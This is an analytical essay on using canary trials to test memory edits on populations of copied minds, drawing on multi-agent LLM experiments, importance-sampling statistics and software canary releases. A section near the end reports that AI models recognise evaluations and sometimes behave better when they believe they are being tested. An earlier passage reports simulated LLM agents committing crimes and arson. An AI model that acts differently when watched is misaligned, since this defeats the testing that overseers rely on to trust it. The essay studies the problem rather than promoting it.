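
Twins are a better guide to copies that have worked apart for decades, though still a rough one. Such copies would share a whole earlier life, which should keep them more alike than twins. But twins usually grow up in one family and one period, while one copy could spend thirty years in an army and the other in an accounting office. The concordance of old copies could therefore be lower than 33%.

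### AI agents with lasting memories

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment on copies. The researchers created 50 agents that ran on one model, each with its own written persona and a memory it kept itself. The agents had no task and could contact one another over three messaging platforms. The researchers started this world ten times from the same state, so each agent existed as ten copies with separate histories, and ran the worlds for about 700 hours in total.

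The ten worlds were similar overall. The researchers counted 32 of 37 measures as stable, including the chance that two agents who were talking would stop. Their criterion was lenient, since a measure could vary between worlds by up to 71% of its average and still count as stable, but most varied far less. In every world, the agents began by talking to many others and ended up with a few regular partners.

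An agent's partners varied much more between worlds. Each world produced about 81 lasting pairs out of 1,225 possible ones. In total, 544 different pairs formed in at least one world, but only 23 formed in four or more. From the published counts, we can calculate the same concordance as for twins. A pair that formed in one world had an 11% chance of forming in each of the others, compared with 6.6% for pairs in general. If each agent kept its number of partners but found them at random, we would expect about 9%. Alisch and colleagues showed that some pairs recur more often than expected by chance, but this result did not hold when they repeated the experiment with ten worlds of another model, Llama 4 Scout.

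So ten copies of one agent, starting in the same place among the same people, mostly ended up among different people. Their different memories could then change how they behaved. When Alisch and colleagues gave an agent the memory of another with a strongly authoritarian persona, its answers to personality tests moved about 60% of the way toward the other agent's. Exchanging the personas instead had a slightly smaller effect. All twenty tests of this kind used the same authoritarian agent, so an agent with a milder persona might have less influence.

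Memories can also change how an agent does its work. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models with no memories, with neutral ones and with biased ones, five times each. Every model used its software tools worse with biased memories than with neutral ones. The neutral memories are an important control because extra text alone can affect a model.

However, different histories do not always produce different reactions. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gave 100 different personas the same life event and measured how much their personality scores changed. Their starting scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points on each trait, but the changes typically had a standard deviation of only 0.19. Comparable human studies find 0.5 to 0.8 for such changes. If copied minds behaved like these personas, copies with very different careers could still respond to an edit in nearly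 the same way, so a varied sample would provide fewer independent observations than the operator expects.

### Different models or different lives

When agents behave differently, the cause may be the model, the role, the other agents around them or chance. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. All five had the same rules and the same ten roles.

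The differences between models were large. The ten Claude agents all survived and committed no crimes, while the Grok agents were all dead within four days, after a wave of violence and arson. The ten Gemini agents also survived, but 5.3% of their actions were crimes. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs of each town had broadly similar results, but they publish figures for only one run of each.

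In the mixed town, agents on the same model also differed.

| Agent in the mixed town | Model | Role | Crimes | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Gemini | Resource strategist | 114 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Gemini | Behaviour analyst | 102 | 3.1% |
| Anchor | Gemini | Conflict mediator | 3 | 0.6% |
| Kade | Claude | Risk researcher | 3 | 0.07% |
| Lovely | Claude | Community anchor | 0 | 0% |

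Flora's crime rate was thirteen times Anchor's, though both ran on Gemini. Their roles do not obviously explain the gap, because Anchor's instructions encouraged physical confrontation. But each role appeared only once in the mixed town, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the role and how much from what happened to the agent. Separating the two would require running Flora many times from the same start, as in the ten worlds of Alisch and colleagues.

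The agents a copy lives among may affect its behavior as much as its role does. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions when they lived among other Grok agents, but only 0.4% in the mixed town. This comparison is also imperfect, since the mixed town had only three Grok agents and the Grok town lasted only a few days. Still, it is a reason not to test canaries only alongside other canaries.

### How an operator could measure divergence

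Every month, an operator of copied minds could save the states of a sample of canaries and a sample of copies from the main population, run each saved state in a test room and give them all the same probe. The working copies would continue undisturbed, as the agents did in the experiment by Alisch and colleagues. But each test would create another copy, which a distressing probe could harm.

The operator should run each saved state several times with different random numbers. Otherwise, a copy that answered oddly once would look like a copy with an odd character. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) found this problem among AI agents that drove simulated cars. The driving styles that some cars seemed to have were specific to a single run, and the random variation from one decision to the next was 1.0 to 4.8 times as large as the differences between the cars' averages.

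Suppose that the operator runs each state r times. The variance among one copy's answers, averaged over all copies, is the within-copy variance W. The variance among the copies' average answers is M, which still contains some of the random noise. The between-copy variance is therefore

B = M − W/r.

If W is 8, M is 3 and each state runs four times, then B is 3 − 8/4 = 1, so two thirds of the apparent difference between copies is noise. Plotting B against the age of the copies shows how quickly they diverge. Comparing the average answers of canaries and main-population copies shows whether the canaries have moved in a different direction from the main population.

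The operator should report both B and its share of the total variance. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) compared the writing of AI agents on the Moltbook network with posts on PTT, a Taiwanese forum. Differences between authors accounted for about 47% of the variance on both, but the variance was almost six times larger on Moltbook because the agents differed more from one another and each agent was less consistent over time.

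Measurements should follow a fixed timetable too. *MicroVerse* (2026), a tool for studying AI agents that can rewrite their own descriptions of their values and goals, records those descriptions at fixed intervals and again when an agent dies. Testing copies only after they had behaved strangely would exaggerate the divergence, while testing only the copies still at work would leave out those that had broken down.

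Choosing what the probe measures matters more than making it precise. A vocabulary test could show that copies have drifted far apart without revealing how they handle grief. The operator would do better to apply a mild, reversible version of the planned edit to each copy and compare how much the copies change. Comparing starting traits is not enough, as shown by the personas that differed widely but changed alike.

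About 200 copies would be enough to estimate the between-copy variance to within roughly 10%, if the scores follow a bell curve and the noise is small. This takes far fewer copies than a search for rare breakdowns, but it also reveals much less about them. If one copy in 10,000 drifts ten standard deviations from the rest, it raises the variance by only 1%, so the operator could measure the ordinary spread accurately and still miss the copy most likely to break down.

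### What fresh and old copies can each tell us

The more alike two copies are, the better one can stand in for the other, but the less a second canary adds to the first. If each copy has a probability p of reacting and the correlation between their reactions is ρ, the formula from the previous section puts the second copy's risk after one clean canary at

p(1 − ρ).

A clean canary therefore reduces the risk to a particular other copy by the fraction ρ, from p to p(1 − ρ). If that copy is also a canary, p(1 − ρ) is its chance of revealing a reaction that the first one missed. At a correlation of 0.9, a clean result removes 90% of the other copy's risk, and a second canary is only 10% as likely as the first to reveal a reaction. At a correlation of 0.1, those figures are 10% and 90%.

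The choice of canaries depends on who will receive the edit. Fresh canaries suit a main population of fresh copies, but if the copies in that population have had ten years of separate experience, the operator should choose canaries at random from among them. If 3,000 such canaries all stay well, the bound of 1 in 1,000 applies to the population as a whole, but the operator cannot tell which copies would react.

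Canaries also change during the trial. After a year of observation, a canary that was new at the start is a one-year-old copy, and its good health at that age is weak evidence of how a ten-year-old copy would respond to the edit. The main population has aged by a year too.

Shulman's remedy, deleting copies after a limited time and replacing them with fresh ones, prevents most of this drift. In the model where differences grow by a tenth each day, replacing every copy after ten days keeps the standard deviation at about 5 instead of 256. Limiting copies' lifespans also allows a trial to cover a copy's whole life. If no copy lives longer than a week, a one-week trial can reveal every reaction that has time to occur, and breakdowns that would take a month to develop won't happen.

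Keeping copies short-lived does not prevent a shared reaction, however, such as the one to the sister's photograph. Older copies might differ enough for some to survive it. Variety makes canaries less informative about particular copies, but it also makes the whole population less likely to fail at once.

The greater drawback of short lives is that training takes up more of them. If a job takes three months to learn, copies that live for one month never master it, and copies that live for a year spend a quarter of their lives in training. The employer could avoid this by saving a trained copy as a new template, so that later copies start with the skill. But the new template would also pass on any bad habit or hidden grievance the trained copy had acquired, and it would need its own canaries because the earlier trials tested a different mind. With a thousand specialised jobs and 3,000 canaries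 for each template, a single edit applied to every template would require three million canaries.

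## When does a clean result carry over to copies in other situations?

A clean trial protects the main population only as far as the canaries resemble it. To see how far that is, we can sort all situations into types. Let qᵢ be the share of the main population in type i, and let rᵢ be the probability that a copy there reacts to the edit. The risk to a copy picked at random from the main population is then

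R = Σ qᵢrᵢ.

The canaries face the same types in different shares, cᵢ, so their reaction rate estimates Σ cᵢrᵢ instead, and the error is Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)rᵢ. Canaries are representative if the shares match once the operator merges all types with the same risk, because the error is then zero. The operator can therefore ignore details such as wallpaper unless they change how copies respond to the edit.

### Three canaries for a hundred million copies

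Suppose a tenth of the main population spends its days consoling bereaved customers, but only three of the 3,000 canaries (0.1%) do this work. The operator removes the memory of the sister's death from all 3,000 canaries, and they all stay well.

Three clean results are weak evidence about bereavement work. With no breakdowns among three canaries, the 95% upper bound on the breakdown rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. A tenth of the main population does this work, so up to 6.3% of the main population, or 63 million copies, could break down. An operator who treats all 3,000 canaries as one sample of the main population would get a bound of 0.1%, or one million copies.

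The 6.3% is also the bound for the whole population. If some of the risk were in the other types instead, the 2,997 canaries there would probably have revealed it. If the operator had assigned canaries in proportion to the main population, 300 would have done bereavement work, and the bound for that work would have been 1%, or 0.1% of the main population.

### Reweighting the canaries

Survey statisticians correct an unbalanced sample by weighting each member by the number of people it represents, relative to the average. A canary of type i gets the weight qᵢ/cᵢ. In the example, each of the three canaries in bereavement work has a weight of 100, and each of the others about 0.9. If one of the three breaks down, the estimated rate for the main population is 3.3%, a hundred times the raw rate of 1 in 3,000.

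If no canary breaks down, the weighted estimate is zero, just like the unweighted one. What changes is how much the zero is worth. For unequal weights w, Kish's effective sample size is

(Σw)²/Σw².

The effective sample size here is 3,000²/32,432, or about 277, which gives a zero-event bound of 1.1%. That is more realistic than 0.1% but still far below 6.3%. Kish's formula assumes that results vary equally in every type, but all the danger could lie in the one type that has only three canaries.

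Learning about one distribution from a weighted sample of another is called importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed how large such a sample has to be. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in our notation is

D = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/cᵢ).

Under fairly general conditions, a sample of about exp(D) is both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. In the example, D is 0.37 and exp(D) is only 1.4. But that figure is for estimating something common. For a rare event, Chatterjee and Diaconis compare the canaries only with those cases in the main population where the event occurs, so the answer depends on where the reactions are. Suppose the average rate in the main population is 1 in 1,000:

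- If the reactions occur at the same rate in every type, the sample must be around 1,400, compared with 1,000 for canaries with the right mix.
- If they all occur in bereavement work, where the rate would then be 1%, it must be around 100,000. Only one canary in 1,000 does that work, and only one in 100 of those reacts.

These are orders of magnitude, and a dependable estimate takes several times as many.

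The exponential matters most when situations differ in many ways at once. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example that amounts to 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time in the sample and 70% of the time in the target. The table extends this example to other numbers of features. Its last column gives the sample size estimated from the variance of the weights, the approach behind Kish's formula.

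| Independent features that differ | Sample needed, exp(D) | Sample suggested by the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 61 | 1,700 |
| 100 | 3,700 | 2.8 million |
| 200 | 14 million | 7.8 trillion |

The variance is too pessimistic because a few very large weights dominate it. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the variance-based figure is never smaller than exp(D) and can exceed it by any amount. Even so, reweighting 3,000 canaries that differ from the main population in 200 such features is practically useless for estimating the main population's rate.

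An operator can leave out of the calculation any features that don't affect the reaction. If only ten of the 200 features matter, and the operator knows which ones, the required sample falls from 14 million canaries to about two, before allowing for the rarity of the reaction. Understanding why copies react can reduce the number of canaries needed far more than any statistical method can. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that an operator can also bring the two distributions closer together instead of enlarging the sample, which in the bereavement example means moving 297 canaries to another desk.

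An operator can't rely on the sample itself to reveal a mismatch. In the case with 100 features, Chatterjee and Diaconis drew up to a million samples, and the usual standard error stayed fairly small throughout, even while the estimate was wrong. They suggest instead measuring the heaviest observation's share of the total weight, averaging it over repeated samples, and requiring the average to be below a threshold such as 1%. Each of the three canaries in bereavement work carries 3.3% of the total weight, so the check would give a warning.

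### Situations that no canary met

Chatterjee and Diaconis also describe a case in which their own check fails. In the equivalent case for copies, the canaries are spread evenly over a million types of situation, while half of the main population is in one of them. There is a 99.7% chance that none of the 3,000 canaries is in that type. If none is, all the canaries have the same weight, 0.5, so Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 3,000, as if the match were perfect. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1, and the operator can see this only by knowing the true shares in the main population.

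Weighting cannot repair such a gap, because a weight multiplies an observation and there are no observations here. If canaries cannot enter a type at all, cᵢ is zero and the weight is undefined. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that the sample could in principle contain everything in the target. A trial office with no photographs of the sister fails that requirement. In the worst case, every copy in an untested type breaks down, so a type that holds 5% of the main population adds 5 percentage points to the possible breakdown rate, however many canaries stay well elsewhere.

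The operator can estimate how much the canaries have missed. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this the missing probability mass, the total probability of all types absent from the sample. The standard estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of types that appear exactly once divided by the number of exposures. If 150 types appear exactly once in 3,000 exposures, about 150/3,000, or 5%, of new exposures will be of a type that no canary has met.

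If no other canary met an exposure's type, that exposure would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 2,999. This is true of 150 of the 3,000 exposures, or one in twenty, so we should expect about one in twenty of the next exposures to be new. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most about 0.62/n. With n = 3,000, the typical error is therefore at most about 1.4 percentage points.

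In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied the estimate to software testing with fuzzers, which feed a program millions of randomly altered inputs to try to crash it. He treats each path through the tested program as a species and each input as a caught animal. After 12 hours, a fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs on an image library and found nearly 5,000 paths but no crash. It had followed 447 of those paths only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million.

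Böhme uses this figure as an upper bound on the residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals a fault. An undiscovered crash counts as an undiscovered species, so new crashes cannot be more probable than new species in general. But the bound is loose. If the inputs are independent, the rule of three puts the crash rate after 12 hours below 1 in 21 million, about 150 times lower. In the same way, 3,000 clean canaries limit the reaction rate to 0.1% even if 5% of exposures are of unseen types, provided the main population has the same mix. The 5% matters if the mix changes. For example, when the employer opens the family albums to everyone, a type of exposure that was too rare for any canary to meet becomes a daily one for every copy.

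A footnote in *STADS* limits its claims to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Likewise, the 5% for copies applies only to new situations of the kind that the trial produces. Three thousand canaries in a peaceful office may encounter almost every situation that can arise there without ever encountering a war.

The estimate also depends on how the operator sorts situations. It is 100% if every exposure gets its own label, because all 3,000 types then appear once, and zero if "office work" is a single type. The types should be narrow enough that copies in situations of the same type react alike, but the operator may not know how narrow that is before seeing a reaction. Counting separate features instead of whole situations also distorts the estimate. In a program, one input that reaches an unexplored function runs many new statements at once, and *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026)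 addresses the overestimate of risk that results if testers ignore such connections. Similarly, a new office brings new colleagues, tasks and pictures at once, but it is only one discovery.

Adapting the trial as it runs can also make a forecast wrong. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs, so that the chance of finding a particular error rises during the test. In the *STADS* experiment, Böhme's method predicted ten minutes into the test that the fuzzer would have run 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes. It had run 83.3%, because it had adapted in the meantime. Operators are right to move canaries toward situations that looked worrying, but they should not then apply the simple formula to the combined record.

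### Measuring the match

Testers of driverless cars have begun to measure representativeness. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) compares the mix of conditions in a set of test scenarios with the mix on real roads. One of its measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each condition's share of the test scenarios and its share on real roads. It is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no conditions in common.

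Because no reaction rate exceeds 1, the true rates in the two populations cannot differ by more than this distance between their mixes. In the bereavement example, the distance is 0.099, so the true breakdown rate could be zero among the canaries and almost 10% among copies in the other situations.

The real mix is rarely known exactly, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues infer it from observations and a prior guess. Varying how strongly they trust the guess gives a range of distances. Their example has 1,600 scenarios in 32 types, defined by five features such as weather and traffic, with extra weight on difficult conditions. The distances range from 0.0011 to 0.0045, which they take to mean that the scenarios are highly representative.

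That example shows how the calculation works, but it is weaker evidence of a good match. The same 1,600 scenarios appear to supply both the test mix and the observations of the road, so the two were bound to agree, and the small distance between them comes only from the prior guess. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave the problem of shared data to future work. An operator of a copied population would be falsely reassured in the same way if they inferred the main population's situations from the canaries' records. They could instead count the situations of all the copies, as long as the logs record the features that matter.

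Even a real distance of 0.0045 would be large when the catastrophe is rare. Up to 0.45% of the main population, or 4.5 million copies, could be in situations that the canaries missed. That is more than four times the million breakdowns that remain possible when none of 3,000 representative canaries breaks down.

### What has to be the same in both populations

Reweighting combines the risk for each type, measured in the trial, with that type's share of the main population. This works only if the risk within each type is the same in the trial and the main population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers may assume this. In their example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and the researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the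 researchers can average the age groups' results, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population.

Suppose the trial recorded people's language skills instead of their ages, and that skill tends to rise with age but has no influence on the response. If New Yorkers are the same age as Los Angeles residents but learn languages earlier, the difference in skills is irrelevant and the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The data on skills look the same in both cases, so researchers can't use a statistical test on them to choose the right formula. They have to know what caused the difference between the cities.

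A copy's job title could mislead an operator if the risk of the memory edit depends on how long the copy has lived since it left the template. "Senior clerk" may seem a good substitute for age, but the trial office may promote copies after one year and the main population after ten. Reweighting by job title would then apply the clean record of one-year-old canaries to copies ten times as old.

Pearl and Bareinboim also warn about features that the treatment itself changes. After the edit, a copy might start asking colleagues about its family, and copies that ask might be the ones that break down. To adjust for asking, the operator needs to know how many copies in the main population will ask after the edit. Pearl and Bareinboim give a formula that uses data from people in the new population who already receive the treatment. No copy in the main population has had the edit, so the operator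 can't use that formula and should adjust only for features fixed before the edit, such as age and assignment.

Their general method is to draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every cause that may work differently in the two populations. The result carries over if the analyst can rewrite it so that the parts that differ can be learned by observing the new population, and the parts that require an experiment are the same in both. For the overall effect of a treatment, this condition is both necessary and sufficient. Leaving something unmarked assumes that it works the same way in both populations, and the strongest such assumption is that the reaction itself does. This is more believable for copies of one template than for people in two cities, but only while the copies have not changed in some way that the diagram leaves out.

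### Reusing a clean record after a change

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* calculates how much evidence a long clean record in one context provides about another context where the operator has only a short clean record. For example, a driverless car has run without failure in autumn and winter, and an assessor wants to know how safe it is in spring and summer. The assessor is 80% sure beforehand that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 per scenario, and 90% sure that the rate in summer is no higher than in winter. The method then finds the lowest confidence the assessor could have, consistent with those beliefs, that the summer rate is below 1 in 1,000.

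In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 clean summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence from 0.844 to 0.899, and a longer winter record would add little. Winter scenarios cannot rule out the 10% chance that summer is worse, because a car that is safe in winter and dangerous in summer would produce the same winter record.

It is uncertain exactly how many summer scenarios alone would raise confidence from 0.844 to 0.899. The formula for a single context gives about 550, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 120. Because the paper omits its proof, the levelling off in confidence is safer to rely on than either number.

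It also matters whether the new conditions are harsher or milder. This example applies evidence from a harsh season to a milder one, where adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9%. A trial of copies would more often go from a quiet office to a busy population, and few operators could then defend a 90% belief that the new context is no worse. Testing canaries in the hardest conditions first would make their record easier to reuse, though it would also expose them to more harm.

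A clean record from one setting can become less convincing as it grows very long. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who has some doubt that successive results are independent. As clean results accumulate, the confidence that the method guarantees rises at first, then falls and eventually approaches zero. This happens because a system that spends long periods in easy conditions can produce a very long clean run even if its overall failure rate is too high. A long clean record from one office may therefore show only that conditions there were easy.

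Salako and Muhammad also found that knowing the possible types of failure makes no difference to the result until a failure occurs. After a single failure, in one of their cases, an assessor who takes its type into account needs about 10 trillion more clean decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who ignores the type would stop after about a thousandth as many. An operator who logs a broken canary without recording how it broke could likewise resume the trial far too early.

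### Who becomes a canary

Pearl and Bareinboim deal with naturally arising differences between populations and set aside those that investigators create when they choose their samples. For canaries, the differences created by sampling could be the larger problem. If investigators ask for volunteers, which seems the decent way to recruit for a dangerous trial, copies that feel steady will probably volunteer more readily than those that feel close to breaking.

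Suppose a tenth of the copies are fragile, and the edit breaks 1% of these and none of the others. The rate in the main population is then 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 canaries drawn at random have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. If fragile copies are only a tenth as likely to volunteer, they make up about 1.1% of the volunteers, and 3,000 volunteers have only a 28% chance of revealing it. The operator would need about 27,000 volunteers for a 95% chance. Reweighting could correct the estimated rate, but only if the operator knew which copies were fragile.

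Employers' choices of canaries can be just as misleading. A manager asked to supply canaries may offer the best workers, because they will make the trial succeed, or the worst, because the company can spare them. A copy that already plans to change sides may volunteer if canaries receive more trust afterward, or stay away if they face closer inspection. In each case, the reason a copy became a canary could also affect how it reacts.

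An operator should draw canaries at random from a complete list of the copies now running. A random sample tends to match the population in every respect, including those nobody recorded. If a tenth of the copies do bereavement work, usually about 270 to 330 of the 3,000 canaries will too. Very small types can still be missed. A type with 100,000 of the billion copies has a 74% chance of contributing no canary, so an operator worried about such a type should deliberately add canaries from it and give them smaller weights.

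The chosen copies have to stay in their jobs for this to work. Moving them to a trial office would keep the right mix of memories but lose the mix of situations. The operator also has to count the copies that managers excuse. If 150 of the 3,000 are too busy to take part, the trial provides no evidence about the 5% of the population like them. Even with a fair draw, it remains an open question whether the operator may expose a copy that has not agreed. If copies can refuse, those that do leave a similar gap.

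A random draw of single copies also doesn't test how copies will fare after the release, when nobody remembers the sister's death. Each canary works among unedited copies of the same person, who still remember the death and may mention it. The canaries could break down because of contradictions that the main population will never hear, or stay well because colleagues can explain the gaps. Editing whole teams at random would come closer to the final situation but would give fewer independent observations.

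### Copies that suspect a test

If a copy behaves differently when it believes someone is testing it, that belief is part of its situation. When every canary knows its role, the trial includes no copies that believe they are unobserved, though almost all copies in the main population may believe this. Weighting can't correct for this gap either, because the trial has no such copies to weight.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects copies in unusual situations to suspect a simulation and behave especially loyally. A staged bribe would then measure how a copy acts when it thinks its employer is watching. This could sometimes help the employer, because a working copy that also suspects a simulation when offered a real bribe will refuse for the same reason, and the test result carries over. The result does not carry over when the copy can tell the real offer from a test, for example because the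 real event includes something testers could not have produced.

AI models already show that this concern is realistic. Several research groups have found that leading models can tell evaluations from ordinary use much better than chance, though not perfectly. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and in some experiments models behaved better when they identified the scenario as a test. How often this happens varies with the model and the test, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

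More canaries may not solve the problem, because copies of one template probably notice the same clues that they are being tested. If a setup has a 50% chance of fooling the template, no number of copies in that setup can raise the chance of catching a hidden change of loyalty above 50%. Adding different setups would raise that limit, but perhaps not by much, since the same testers would probably build them all and leave the same clues.

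Unlike a person, a working copy can be saved in the middle of an ordinary day, edited, and then run through the rest of that day in a replica of its surroundings. The copy's memories of that morning are genuine, so they give it no reason to suspect a trial. However, the replica must respond convincingly to whatever the copy does next, such as phoning an old friend, and this becomes harder the longer the trial lasts.

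Awareness can also make an edit look worse than it is. A canary that knows it may break down could become anxious and search its memory for gaps it would otherwise never have noticed. To measure this, the operator could tell some unedited copies that they may have received the edit and compare their breakdowns with those of unedited copies that were told nothing. This would show how much harm the warning alone causes, but the operator would have to frighten healthy copies.

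## What do software canary releases catch, and what do they miss?

Nobody has run a canary trial on copied minds, but software companies run them on programs every day and publish accounts of some that failed. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system Google built for these trials. At the time, Google was using them to evaluate hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

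Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a live service for a limited time and evaluating the result. The rest of the service is the control. Engineers do this even after thorough testing, because no test environment matches the live service exactly. In Google's experience, new programs and new settings trigger most incidents.

In the guide's main example, a new version fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. The example assumes that engineers take equally long to notice and reverse the fault with or without a canary, so the canary cuts the damage to a twentieth of what a full release would cause but doesn't provide an earlier warning.

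Failures in a small canary group are also easy to overlook. An overall error rate of 1% may look like ordinary noise, so engineers have to count errors separately for each version. This matters even more with copies, because if all 3,000 canaries broke down, the breakdown rate across the billion copies would rise by only 3 in a million.

### Choosing the canaries and the control

Google advises making a canary group large enough, and running it long enough, to represent the full release, but gives no formula for its size. The more alike the requests are, the less traffic the trial needs. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a trial run when traffic is light will miss them. For slow work such as video encoding, the trial should last at least as long as one job. These requirements often conflict with the release schedule, since a team that releases every day can't give each canary a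 week. Google also strongly advises against running several canary trials at once, because they can contaminate each other's results.

For the edit that removes a sister's death, the equivalent of one job might be a year, because the anniversary comes only once a year. A week-long trial that started a few days before the anniversary could cover it, but would still miss the sister's birthday.

As in drug trials, the control has to run at the same time as the canary, so the guide warns against replacing the whole system and comparing the days before with the days after. The metrics also have to cover only the time the canary is running. If a canary runs for half an hour and the metric counts errors over the past hour, errors from before the release will count against the canary.

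The change can also harm the control group. In software, the canary's response to a user's first request may alter the second request, which then goes to the control. Similarly, an edited copy might cause an unedited colleague to break down by asking how their sister is. If both groups get worse together, comparing them won't reveal the problem, so Google recommends judging the canary against absolute standards too.

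The automated service that Davidovič and Beyer describe tests only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control. They stress that it does not try to establish whether the canary is healthy in absolute terms. If overwork causes 5% of unedited copies to break down every month, an edit will pass the test if edited copies break down at the same rate.

Its tests are also relative, for example whether a metric has risen by more than 5%. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that such tests work very badly when the metric is normally zero. The number of catastrophic reactions is usually zero, so a fixed rule, such as stopping at the first unexplained breakdown, would be better than a general comparison.

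The service also learns from earlier releases. If a test usually fails when engineers change a particular program, the service ignores the failure. An engineer who keeps retrying a dangerous release can therefore train the service to accept it. People can make the same mistake without the software. After several edits that left copies tearful for a week, they may stop worrying when another edit does the same.

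Davidovič and Beyer believe the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, but they could not measure this directly. They considered ignoring some of its warnings to see what would happen, but decided outages vary too much for the result to be clear. Instead, they looked through large outages for ones the service could have prevented but had not. This was a good way to find missing features, but it doesn't show what fraction of faults canaries catch.

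### How many metrics, and how good

Google suggests choosing the few metrics that best indicate problems users would notice, perhaps no more than a dozen. One reason is false alarms. Suppose that a release is harmless and the operator tests twelve independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^12 = 46%.

In Google's service, one failed check fails the whole evaluation, so this arithmetic applies directly, although metrics that rise and fall together produce fewer false alarms. Too many false alarms can lead people to ignore them. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which engineers disregarded a failed canary and released a broken program.

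The operator can bring the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5% by testing each of the twelve metrics at the 0.42% level. By the usual approximation, keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given change then takes about 1.75 times as many canaries as testing one metric at 5%. With a hundred metrics, it takes about 2.4 times as many. This increase is modest, and it is a smaller burden than deciding what counts as normal for each metric and keeping that decision up to date.

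If a metric registers only a share s of reactions, a trial needs about 1/s times as many canaries. For example, a trial that would otherwise need 3,000 canaries needs 30,000 if the metric registers one reaction in ten.

False alarms about individual copies can increase the number of canaries needed even further. Suppose a distress questionnaire flags 90% of copies that are breaking down and 1% of healthy ones. Among 3,000 canaries, it will flag about 30 healthy copies, give or take five or six, so three real breakdowns would be hard to distinguish from that variation. Even if the operator knows the exact false-alarm rate from the main population, it would need about 100,000 canaries for an 80% chance of detecting the edit. Without false alarms, it would need about 1,800.

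Interviewing the flagged canaries solves most of this problem. The questionnaire flags only about 33 of the 3,000 canaries, so the operator can interview each of them at length. If the interviews reliably separate real breakdowns from false flags, the original 3,000 canaries have a 93% chance of revealing the edit. The interviews can't find breakdowns that the questionnaire missed.

Averages can hide a rare harm. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, give an example from Netflix, where they work. A new version of the app can leave the average delay before a film starts unchanged while making very long delays more common, which Netflix's engineers consider a severe fault. Similarly, if an edit raises the mood of 999 copies in 1,000 by a tenth of a point and lowers the other copy's by 50 points, the average mood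 still improves.

### Watching the trial as it runs

An operator who waits until the end of a trial to check the results may leave canaries suffering needlessly. But an operator who repeatedly runs an ordinary significance test as data comes in, a practice known as peeking, will get many false alarms, because each test is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the threshold.

Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 harmless releases and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests at the 5% significance level gave 64 and 57 false alarms. Their own sequential test, which controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial however often the operator looks, gave none.

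For example, suppose 1 unedited copy in 10,000 breaks down during a trial, and the operator fears that the edit raises this to 1 in 1,000. The operator keeps a score that starts at 1. Each breakdown multiplies it by 10, because a breakdown is ten times as probable if the edit is harmful. Each canary that stays well multiplies it by about 0.9991. If the edit is harmless, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check after every copy and stop when the score reaches 20. This happens if two canaries break down among the first 1,800 or so, or three among the first 4,300. The calculation assumes that the canaries' outcomes are independent.

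Lindon and colleagues designed a test to detect any change in a metric, not just one specified in advance. The test draws an uncertainty band around the whole distribution of results in each group. It raises an alarm if the bands separate, and ends the trial without an alarm once any remaining difference must be smaller than the engineers care about.

In one trial at Netflix, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped films from playing. Netflix's earlier method would have taken at least half an hour.

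With 3,000 observations in each group, continuous monitoring gives bands almost twice as wide as those for a single look, so it needs nearly four times as many observations to be as precise. Netflix can meet this requirement because it collects data very quickly. When events arrive slowly, as on a rarely used device, the test takes longer, and usage patterns may change in the meantime.

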